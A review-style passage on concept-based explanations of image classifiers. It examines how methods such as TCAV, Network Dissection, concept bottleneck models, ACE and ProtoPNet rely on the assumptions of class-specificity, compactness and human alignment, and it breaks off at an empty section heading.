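# Class-Specific, Compact and Human-Aligned: Three Assumptions in Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

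## Concept-based explanations and the three assumptions

Concept-based explanation methods explain a neural network's output using concepts such as "wheel", "fur" or "striped", whereas older methods point to pixels. Most of this research is on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Researchers usually test the methods on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as zebras and school buses.

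A classifier is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers it receives. An activation is the vector a layer computes for an image or for one position in it. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, late layers roughly preserve the image's spatial arrangement. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses networks that reduce a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each. A vision transformer, the newer design, divides the photograph into small squares and keeps one vector, called a patch token, for each square. In both designs, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.

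### Where and what

Early explanations of classifiers were mostly heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its influence on a logit. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, objected that heatmaps show where a model looks "but not what it sees". Their example is a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a standard ImageNet classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap shows which region influenced the label, but not what about an astronaut suggests a shovel. Their concept-based analysis found "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. The researchers chose these names by interpreting sample images, so the explanation is plausible rather than proven, but a sceptic can look at the training photographs of shovels.

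A heatmap also covers only one photograph. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, imagine two pictures of cats, with the ears brighter in one heatmap than in the other. This difference doesn't show how much ears matter for the class "cat". In Kim and colleagues' experiments with people, as described by Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, participants who saw identical pixel-based explanations confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions.

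### Defining, showing and weighing a concept

Researchers have no agreed definition of a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues list desirable properties rather than define it. A survey by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, found several usages, including a notion that natural language can describe and a meaningful region of an image. The first definition excludes concepts that language can't describe, and the second excludes concepts that depend on the whole scene, though whether networks have such concepts ought to be an empirical question. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid this problem by treating a concept as any function that gives each input a number between 0 and 1.

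For comparing methods, it is best to define a concept similarly broadly, as a pattern in a network's internal activity that recurs across inputs and that a method uses as a unit of explanation. Most methods represent a concept as a concept direction, a vector in the same space as the activations. All the directions a method extracts from a layer form a dictionary. A small dictionary made for one class is also called a "concept bank".

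In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) present a classifier whose concepts are part of its computation. Their slides divide the work of any concept method into three tasks.

Defining the concepts comes first. A person can supply example images, or an algorithm can search the activations for recurring patterns.

Next, the method has to show each concept to a reader, usually through the images that activate it most, with the relevant area marked by an activation map or an attribution map. An activation map shows where the concept is active inside the network; researchers typically enlarge a coarse grid, such as 7 by 7, and lay it over the image. An attribution map shows which input pixels a concept or a logit depends on. The two maps can differ a good deal, because one position in a late layer may draw on an area of the image far larger than the grid square that covers it. Lee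 and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for concepts within an image rely on activations lining up with image positions, and that vision transformers break this direct link.

The remaining job is to measure how much each concept matters for the output. TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, nudges the activation of each image in a class along the concept direction and reports the share of images whose logit would rise. This estimates the concept's influence from outside the network, which may or may not use that direction as a unit. Such methods are post-hoc, meaning that they apply to a finished model without changing it. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network actually computes, and a post-hoc method can be unfaithful in any of the three jobs.

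### Activations as sums of concepts

The methods look very different on the page, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main algorithms for finding concepts share one form:

activation ≈ concept amounts × dictionary

A made-up case shows how it works. Suppose a layer has three numbers per image and the dictionary has two directions, "wheel" = (2, 0, 1) and "yellow" = (0, 1, 1). A photograph of a school bus produces the activation (3.9, 2.8, 5.2). The best fit uses 2 units of wheel and 3 of yellow:

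2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5)

The fit misses the true activation by (−0.1, −0.2, 0.2), an error of length 0.3. If the last layer computes the "school bus" logit with weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), one unit of wheel adds 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 to the logit and one unit of yellow adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The explanation attributes 5 points to wheel and 3 to yellow, 8 in total, while the network's real logit is 7.9. For "moving van", with weights (1, −1, 0), wheel contributes +4 and yellow contributes −3. Wheel is a shared concept here because it raises both logits.

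With many images, the activations become the rows of a matrix A, and the method finds amounts U and directions V such that A ≈ UVᵀ. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints". Clustering assigns each row a single concept, so the bus would have to count as either wheel or yellow. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows mixtures but no negative numbers in either matrix. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that computes the amounts and keeps only a few above zero, usually from a very large dictionary of directions.

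The form also makes faithfulness partly measurable. A concept-based explanation describes how the network would run on the reconstructed activation, (4, 3, 5) in the example, rather than the real one. Kůr and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the output is at most the reconstruction error times a constant, which is the largest change in output that one unit of change in the activation can cause. For the bus logit, that constant is about 1.22, so the bound is 0.37, and the actual error is 0.1. They also proved that when everything after the concepts is linear, as it is here, the contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed logit. Neither result ensures that people can understand the explanation. A dictionary with one direction for each raw number in the layer reconstructs every activation perfectly but doesn't help a person understand the network, so methods add other kinds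 of restrictions.

### The three assumptions

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues identify three such restrictions in earlier work. These come from how researchers choose the rows of the matrix A and how they name and test the result, not from the equation itself.

Class-specificity is the assumption that each concept belongs to a single output class, so a method can find the concept from that class's images and weigh it only for that class's logit. Methods usually make this assumption through their choice of images. ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, starts from images of one class. ICE, introduced by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, fitted a separate factorisation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This can merge distinct concepts, as the bus example shows. If every bus photograph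 contains wheel and yellow in the same ratio, a factorisation of bus photographs alone needs only one direction, (4, 3, 5), for something like "yellow thing on wheels". Adding photographs of white vans would separate the two concepts, but a class-specific method uses only the bus photographs.

Class-specificity can also be built in through training. ProtoPNet, the network of Chen and colleagues, classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned prototypes, ten for each class. During training, a penalty pushes images of other classes away from these prototypes. This makes the network at least partly class-specific, whereas a post-hoc method that assumes class-specificity may be wrong about the network it explains.

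Compactness is the assumption that a concept depends on a small part of the image, such as an object part, so that a cut-out is enough to find it and to show it. Methods build in this assumption when they choose what a row of A represents. ACE divides each photograph into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which on average cover about 7, 2 and 1 per cent of the picture. CRAFT uses rectangular crops. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) blanks out everything outside a segment before running it through the network, with the stated aim of removing context. If the network does rely on context, no row can represent a concept that needs the whole scene.

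Some researchers treat compactness as a standard models should meet. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) argues that a model should predict a concept only from the concept's own region, because features elsewhere don't affect whether the concept is actually present. This is a reasonable requirement when building a model, but a poor assumption when explaining an existing one. If the model does use features outside that region, readers need to see the wider region.

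Human alignment is the assumption that concepts match categories people already use. Some methods build it in by having people choose the concepts. TCAV tests concepts that a user defines with example images, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict a given list of concepts, such as 112 attributes of birds, and then to classify from those predictions alone. Other methods make the assumption when they evaluate a network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored a network's channels by their overlap with human-labelled image areas. They warned that a channel will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that is missing from their labels.

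A weaker version of human alignment requires only that people can recognise a concept once they see examples, whether or not anyone had listed it beforehand. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) built something like this into the training of *PIP-Net*. The network learns to treat two altered versions of an image patch as the same prototype, and they chose alterations after which the two still look alike to people.

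### An assumption or a choice

Each restriction can be read as a claim about the model or as a choice about what to show the reader. For example, the claim that the network uses a concept for only one class can be false, but how the network works cannot refute a decision to list only the concepts that matter for one class.

There are good reasons for such choices. Human studies in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) set an upper limit of 32 concepts per explanation, while established methods had used 112, 660 or 1,197. But a short list can come from a large dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) describes one dictionary of 49,152 directions for all classes, and a reader interested in buses can look up the few most active on buses.

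A choice can be useful even when the matching claim is known to be false. The bird labels available to Koh and colleagues were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". This made some individual labels wrong, but the resulting models still predicted the cleaned-up attributes with an error of about 3 per cent. Problems arise when a reader mistakes a choice for a finding. A method that factorises each class separately cannot return a shared concept, so the absence of such concepts from its output is no evidence that the network lacks them. Similarly, a method that only handles crops cannot show that a network lacks large concepts, and a test that uses only named concepts cannot show that it lacks unnamed ones.

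### Which methods assume what

In their slides, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues group earlier methods by their restrictions. The table below does the same, with corrections from the methods' own papers.

| Method family | One class only | Small region | Human categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching channels to labels (Network Dissection) | No | No; labels run from object parts to whole scenes | Yes, in the test |
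| Concepts chosen by people (TCAV, concept bottleneck models) | No | No | Yes, in the vocabulary |
| Prototypes reserved for classes (ProtoPNet) | Yes | Yes, one grid position | No labels for parts |
| Shared prototypes (PIP-Net) | No | Yes, one patch | Indirectly, through training |
| Clustered segments (ACE, VCC) | Yes | Yes, but of varying size | No labels |
| Factorised positions (ICE) | Yes | No set size | No labels |
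| Factorised crops (CRAFT) | Yes | Yes, crops | No labels |
| Sparse autoencoders on positions or patch tokens | No | No set size | No labels |

The slides and the paper need small corrections. The slides list only CRAFT and PIP-Net under fixed sizes or crops, but ProtoPNet belongs there too, because each of its prototypes covers a single position in the 7 by 7 grid. The paper lists VCC among methods with a fixed concept size, but Kowal and colleagues let the number of segments vary with the image. The slides' heading "part-based or predefined" groups ProtoPNet and PIP-Net with concept bottleneck models, although neither prototype network uses part labels.

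Methods that take their vocabulary from people mostly don't restrict a concept's class or size, while most methods without such a vocabulary restrict one or both. One likely reason is that an algorithm without labels needs another way to keep its output readable. Lee and colleagues give the restriction to connected image regions as an example. Sparse autoencoders are the exception in the table, but they have assumptions of their own. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several sparse autoencoder designs on the same image features and found that they differed in how cleanly their best concepts picked out single classes.

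## Concepts chosen by people in advance (2017 to 2020)

The simplest way to get concepts that people understand is to start with a list of human categories and look for them in the network. Lee and colleagues argue that users can follow an explanation only if its concepts come from a vocabulary they share with the model. Network Dissection and TCAV search trained networks for the listed categories, while concept bottleneck models build them into the network.

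### Matching channels to labelled regions

Network Dissection examines the channels of a convolutional layer, each of which produces one activation map per image. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each channel, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. They then enlarged each activation map to the size of the labelled image, kept the area above that level, and compared it with the area labelled as, say, "lamp":

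overlap score = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one area

Both counts cover the whole data set, so a channel's activity where there is no lamp lowers its score. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low. If the two areas were equal in size, only about 8 per cent of each would have to overlap.

They also asked people to judge the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Among channels that people could interpret at all, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first. They accepted 91 and 82 per cent, respectively, of the labels that other people had written for those layers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical, noting that the best examples shown overlap by only 30 per cent and that about three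 quarters of the listed concepts match no channel. It also objects that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the channel for that concept.

A concept without a matching channel may still be in the network. Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of one AlexNet layer, so that each new channel was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of matched concepts fell by 80 per cent, although the layer held the same information. They concluded that single channels match human concepts better than random mixtures do. The experiment also means that a layer can match few concepts because of how it spreads information over its channels.

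### Testing a concept the user supplies

TCAV avoids this problem by allowing any direction in activation space. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the concept direction v is the vector perpendicular to its boundary. For an image with activation a, Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of a class to the concept as a directional derivative:

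S = ∇h(a) · v

Here h is the class's logit as a function of the activation, and ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit rises with each number in a. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

In the school bus example, the logit has weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), so ∇h is the same for every image. Scaled to length 1, the wheel direction (2, 0, 1) gives S = 1.12 and the yellow direction (0, 1, 1) gives S = 0.71. Both concepts get a TCAV score of 1, because the score depends only on whether S is positive for each image. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the score also doesn't distinguish a negative influence from no influence, since both give 0.

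Even a random set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras.

They also built a test with a roughly known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions of varying reliability, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52 per cent of the time, about chance.

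The user names a TCAV concept, but its direction depends on whatever the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the suits in the CEO photographs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that these directions can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

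### Building the list into the network

A concept bottleneck model computes f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into one score per listed concept and f turns those scores into a class. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training it. The independent method trains f on the true concept labels, the sequential method trains f on the scores that g produces, and the joint method trains f and g together to minimise class error plus a constant λ times concept error.

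One experiment used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The independent and sequential models misclassified about 24 per cent of test images and the joint model 20 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for a standard network. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck models used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than the standard network.

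Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird concepts out of the standard network with linear classifiers, much as TCAV does. The classifiers got 9 per cent of the concept labels wrong, about three times as many as the bottleneck models. A network trained only to name species evidently doesn't store all the listed attributes in an easily readable form, so it was already doubtful that the assumption of human alignment held for such a network.

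### Concepts missing from the list

None of these methods can report a concept that nobody listed. If a channel detects such a concept, Network Dissection gives the channel a low score and may label it with the name of a similar concept. TCAV covers only the concepts its user chose to test. A bottleneck model has no score for an unlisted concept but may still use one, because its concept scores are graded numbers and training can encode extra information in their exact values. Researchers call this leakage.

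*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a list of concepts can miss. It used a linear formula based on 112 labelled objects and parts to try to reproduce the outputs of a scene-recognition network. When the outputs were grouped into "indoor" and "outdoor", six attributes, including sky, floor and tree, were enough to reproduce 95.7 per cent of them. With 16 scene categories, the formula reproduced only 46.2 per cent. A linear formula based on the network's own activations reproduced 78.0 per cent on the same images, so most of the gap is probably visual information that the list lacks. The images that strongly activated the unexplained part included bowling alleys.

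Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that concept lists are normally incomplete. A bottleneck that blocks all leakage then loses accuracy, so the paper recommends allowing a "benign" form that supplies the missing information. This is a sensible way to build an accurate model, but it means that the named concepts don't fully explain the output.

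### One network, two sets of labels

An explanation depends on the labelled images as well as the list of concepts. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, from the same group as *ELUDE*, explained one scene classifier twice, once with labelled photographs from ADE20k and once with photographs from Pascal. A simple linear explanation of "hockey arena" used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 channels very different labels depending on the collection (69 by the count in the paper's appendix). It labelled one channel a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

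For TCAV, the researchers learned directions for 32 concepts from each collection. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet both sets of directions recognised their concepts well. Many different directions can apparently separate pictures with a ceiling from pictures without one, so a direction that does this well isn't necessarily the one the network uses.

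Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the datasets' photographs. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or animal on a bed. The researchers recommend using labelled images that resemble the training data, but admit few such collections exist.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They measured this with normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above images without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6 per cent for Broden concepts and 37.5 per cent for scene classes. For the bird data, it was 2.3 per cent for attributes and 65.9 per cent for species. One explanation of the class "bathroom" relied on toilet (39.9 per cent), shower (18.8),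 countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6), all of which scored lower than bathroom itself (43.3). If the network recognised bathrooms by first recognising these objects, we would expect it to recognise the objects better than it recognises bathrooms.

This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because several weak cues can add up to a strong one. The comparison was also uneven. The class scores came from networks trained on those classes, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers added to a network trained for something else.

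### How many concepts people can use

The limit of 32 concepts comes from a study in the same paper. Its 125 participants were recruited online, and most knew little about machine learning. Each saw photographs of scenes, ticked which concepts were present, and watched the scores of four candidate classes change accordingly. They then guessed which class the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

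| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 s | n/a | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column uses the class with the highest score given the concepts each participant ticked. The researchers selected images for which ticking the concepts correctly would always lead to the model's class, so the errors come from people misjudging which concepts were present. The advantage over example images is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points).

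Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The limit is based mainly on a separate question that asked participants to weigh shorter explanations against more accurate ones. In response, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. This is better evidence of how many concepts lay users will tolerate than of how many they can understand, and the researchers expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists.

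### Labels assigned by species

Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each bird species because the labels were noisy. A single crowd worker had labelled each photograph, and workers disagreed about, for instance, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Bottleneck models are sensitive to such noise. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrupting 10 per cent of the labels in CUB lowers accuracy by 16.6 per cent.

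The drawback of the vote is that a species-level label can contradict the original label for an image. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the two and found that they agree on about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of, about 55 per cent of the total, raises agreement to only 84 per cent. Both figures somewhat overstate the quality of the labels, because most attributes are absent from most birds and two labels can easily agree on an absence.

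Some of the mismatch occurs because a bird's pose hides its legs or tail, and some because workers made mistakes. The vote also removes real variation, for example between males and females. In roughly 64 per cent of the disagreements, the worker had marked an attribute as present and the species label marked it as absent.

Assigning labels by species also builds in a form of class-specificity. The concepts are nominally shared, because Koh and colleagues kept only attributes that occur in at least ten species. But within a species the label never varies, so it contains no information beyond the species name. A network can learn "black wings" as a list of species that have black wings, recognise the species from any cue, and look up the label. It would get every concept label right without using the appearance of the wings, and training would not discourage this.

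*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested for this shortcut with 38,400 generated pictures of familiar species, each with one attribute changed. A bottleneck model given a picture of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown still predicted a blue crown, along with every other attribute on the Blue Jay's list. Models trained on image-level labels also failed to detect changed attributes reliably, so voting can't be the only cause. Attributes also correlate with species in real photographs, so the training data contains few exceptions.

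Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the species from the image-level concept labels alone. The best reached 37.5 per cent accuracy, while a joint bottleneck model reached 58 per cent when trained with image-level labels and 73 per cent with species-level labels. A model that used only these concepts could score above 37.5 per cent, because the labels are noisy and record only presence or absence. Still, much of the bottleneck models' accuracy must come from information that isn't in the labels, such as cues from other parts of the bird.

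### The case for named concepts

A named concept has a meaning outside the network, so people can check it. Bader and colleagues could call "blue crown" an error only because anyone can see that the crown is yellow. It would be much harder to identify an error in an unnamed direction that behaved the same way.

Domain experts can also use the concept names. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At grade 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

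A bottleneck model allows such a correction in individual cases. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts per knee x-ray with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listed concepts can also make a model more robust. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 63 per cent of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 per cent. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to each concept occurring in several species, and therefore against several backgrounds.

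Correcting a concept score only helps if the score measures the concept it is named after. In a joint model trained with little weight on the concept labels, replacing the predicted concepts for the x-rays with the true ones made the results slightly worse.

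## Concepts found inside one class from image segments (2019)

ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, searches for patterns that recur in small pieces of photographs from one class at a time. It needs neither a list of concepts nor example images of each one, so it can find concepts that a user's list would miss.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already worked within single classes in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015). They clustered a network's activations separately for six kinds of vehicle, because they expected to understand the network better that way. Cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes each got a cluster that detected wheels fairly well (average precision 0.75 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect). Because each class had its own set of clusters, the results don't show whether the network has one wheel pattern or four. The clusters also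 didn't match human part names one to one. Some responded to two to four similar-looking parts, such as side windows and front windows. Others responded to sky or railway tracks, and a few responded to nothing the researchers could identify.

### How ACE works

ACE starts with 50 training photographs of one class. This is where class-specificity enters, since every later step sees only these photographs.

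A simple algorithm then divides each photograph into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, called superpixels. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that textures, object parts and whole objects may each appear as a single segment. This step introduces the compactness assumption. It also serves human alignment, because Ghorbani and colleagues wanted each example of a concept to mean something on its own, which a single pixel usually doesn't.

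Next, ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size and fills the rest of the frame with grey. A car wheel that took up 2 per cent of a photograph now fills much of the frame, without the car or the road. The network, here the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3, processes each enlarged segment, and ACE records the activation at a late layer.

A standard clustering algorithm groups these activations into 25 clusters by distance. Ghorbani and colleagues relied on earlier research in which such distances matched human judgements of similarity, and they describe the clustering as a replacement for a person sorting the segments by hand. They therefore expect the network's groupings to resemble a person's, which is the weaker version of human alignment.

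ACE then discards outliers and scores each remaining cluster with TCAV, using the cluster's segments as the concept's example images. The score applies only to the class the photographs came from.

### What outlier removal discards

Fifty photographs with 145 segments each give about 7,250 segments. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, which leaves at most 1,000 and discards at least 86 per cent.

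It also drops entire clusters. It keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the photographs, or if there are more than twice as many segments as photographs. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example of police vans, asphalt appears in almost every photograph and forms a cluster, while grass that appears in only one should be dropped.

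This filter is a reasonable way to remove clutter, but it tests how common a pattern is, not whether the network uses it. If the network relies on snow in three of the 50 photographs, ACE will probably not report snow. A pattern could be common across ImageNet but too rare within each class to pass the filter. Searching many classes together would make such a pattern easier to find.

The filter also makes the concepts look more coherent, because it removes the more doubtful members of each cluster and leaves readers with examples from the tightest part.

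### What counts as important

Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept important if it must be present for the network to predict the class correctly. They add that the object itself is necessary "while the background color is not". The definition is neutral, but in the example they assume that the network classifies objects as a person would. An explanation should show whether the network needs the background.

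The scoring step doesn't enforce this expectation. In one class, ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues mention duplicates as a possible problem here, but leave open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently. The example also shows that background can score as important.

The scores don't measure necessity either. TCAV can give a concept the highest possible score even if the network would classify every image correctly without it.

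### Whether people recognise the concepts

In the first experiment, 30 participants saw sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. The difference is only 0.3 questions out of 15, and both scores are close to the maximum, so participants seem to have done equally well with both kinds of concept.

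In the second experiment, 30 participants saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful group. They chose the concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent used one of the top two. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These people evidently saw the same thing but disagreed about how much of it the concept covered.

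These results show that a method can find coherent, recognisable concepts without labels. They provide little evidence about whether the network treats each cluster as a unit, because the clustering algorithm returns 25 groups for any collection of activations, and people may find a group coherent simply because its members look alike.

### Whether the network relies on them

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the concepts on the network, using 1,000 new photographs from 100 classes. They assigned each segment to its nearest concept, then added or removed concepts in order of importance. Adding only the top five recovered about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly. Removing concepts in random order reduced accuracy less.

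So the scores identify regions that matter. But the test removes pixels, so grouping the same pixels differently would give the same result. The comparison with random order is also fair only if the concepts are similar in size, because removing a concept that fills half the photograph will affect the model's predictions more than removing a small one, whatever it shows.

In another test, the researchers placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these images correctly in 20 of the 100 classes, and over 40 per cent in more than half of the classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1 per cent of the time. For classes such as zebra, the network can apparently recognise the class from loose pieces of skin, without the animal's shape.

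This is the paper's best evidence for compactness, though it shows only that small pieces can be sufficient. The network may still use the arrangement of parts or the wider scene when they are available. That could explain the lower scores in many classes, but so could poor segments or the unnatural pictures. It would help to also test pictures made from the same classes' unimportant segments, since almost any piece of a zebra photograph might suggest a zebra.

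ACE's best-known finding is that players' jerseys were the most important concept for basketball, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked, so the training data supported the association. Someone listing basketball concepts by hand could easily have left jerseys out, which is a real advantage for automatic discovery. But ACE scored jerseys only for basketball, so its scores don't show whether jerseys also count towards other sports. That would matter if the network misclassified a basketball game as volleyball.

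The paper acknowledges that its method is limited to concepts that are groups of pixels, and that more abstract concepts may be harder to extract. It also reports a few incoherent clusters, though never among a class's five most important concepts. One suggested cause is that things the network treats as similar may not look similar to people. If so, those clusters shouldn't be judged by whether they look coherent to people.

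### Prototypes that belong to one class

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues had introduced a year before ACE, has class-specificity and compactness built in. For 200 bird species it learns 2,000 prototypes. Each is a vector that the network compares with the activation at every position of a 7 by 7 grid:

similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. The network takes the highest similarity over the 49 positions, so a prototype needs to match only one place. In the paper's example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 on one for Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

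At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With just these two prototypes, the logits would be:

clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23

Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

If both prototypes represented something the two species share, each would score 3.954 and both logits would be 1.98. The network couldn't tell the species apart, so the training error would be high. Training also includes the separation cost, the penalty for resembling other classes' prototypes. Chen and colleagues reserved prototypes so that every class would have some, and designed the penalties to favour features characteristic of one class. Later in training, they shrank the negative weights towards zero to avoid explanations of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B".

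They used small patches for two reasons. An earlier prototype network had compared entire images, and smaller prototypes allow finer comparisons, such as matching the head to one prototype and the wing to another. They also wanted the network to reason somewhat like an ornithologist or a radiologist, who points to particular parts and compares them with known cases. The second reason appeals to human alignment, even though nobody labels the parts.

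Training makes each prototype visible by replacing it with the nearest activation from a photograph of the same class. The similarity scores produce the logit, so the explanation is part of the computation, unlike in ACE. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 76 and 80 per cent, depending on the base network, and at most 3.5 points below that of an ordinary classifier.

Class-specificity can hide shared concepts. If the training patches nearest to a prototype come from several classes, Chen and colleagues treat it as probable background and remove it. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, examined the removed prototypes and judged that about 30 per cent represented significant parts of the bird, which had been removed because they occur in several species.

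### Boxes that are smaller than the evidence

ProtoPNet displays a prototype by drawing a box around the top 5 per cent of pixels in its enlarged activation map, which makes the box small. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, objected that the network may use much more of the image than the box shows. In most base networks used with ProtoPNet and its successors, the receptive field of a grid position (the area of the image that can influence it) covers the entire image on average. The smallest average, for VGG19, is about 70 per cent of the image.

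A receptive field shows only which pixels can influence a position, and distant ones may have very little effect in practice. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tested this using a slightly larger box. It changed only pixels outside the box, searching for changes that would weaken the prototype's match. In one example, the similarity fell by 75 per cent. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable of four prototype networks on all but one of the measures. These results refute the idea that the prototype depends only on the box, but they don't show how much the surroundings matter in ordinary photographs, because the search looks for the most damaging changes.

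A misplaced box can also make a network look worse than it is. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compared the boxes with attribution maps and outlines of the birds. The boxes often made the network seem to rely on background, but this largely disappeared with the more faithful maps.

Carmichael and colleagues responded by limiting the network's receptive field so that each position depends on only part of the image, and reported competitive accuracy. Sacha and colleagues trained the network to produce the same activation map when everything outside the active region is hidden. This reduced the problem but increased training time by about 40 per cent.

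Similarly, two patches can be close in activation space without looking alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that specially designed noise or JPEG compression can make ProtoPNet's comparisons misleading.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

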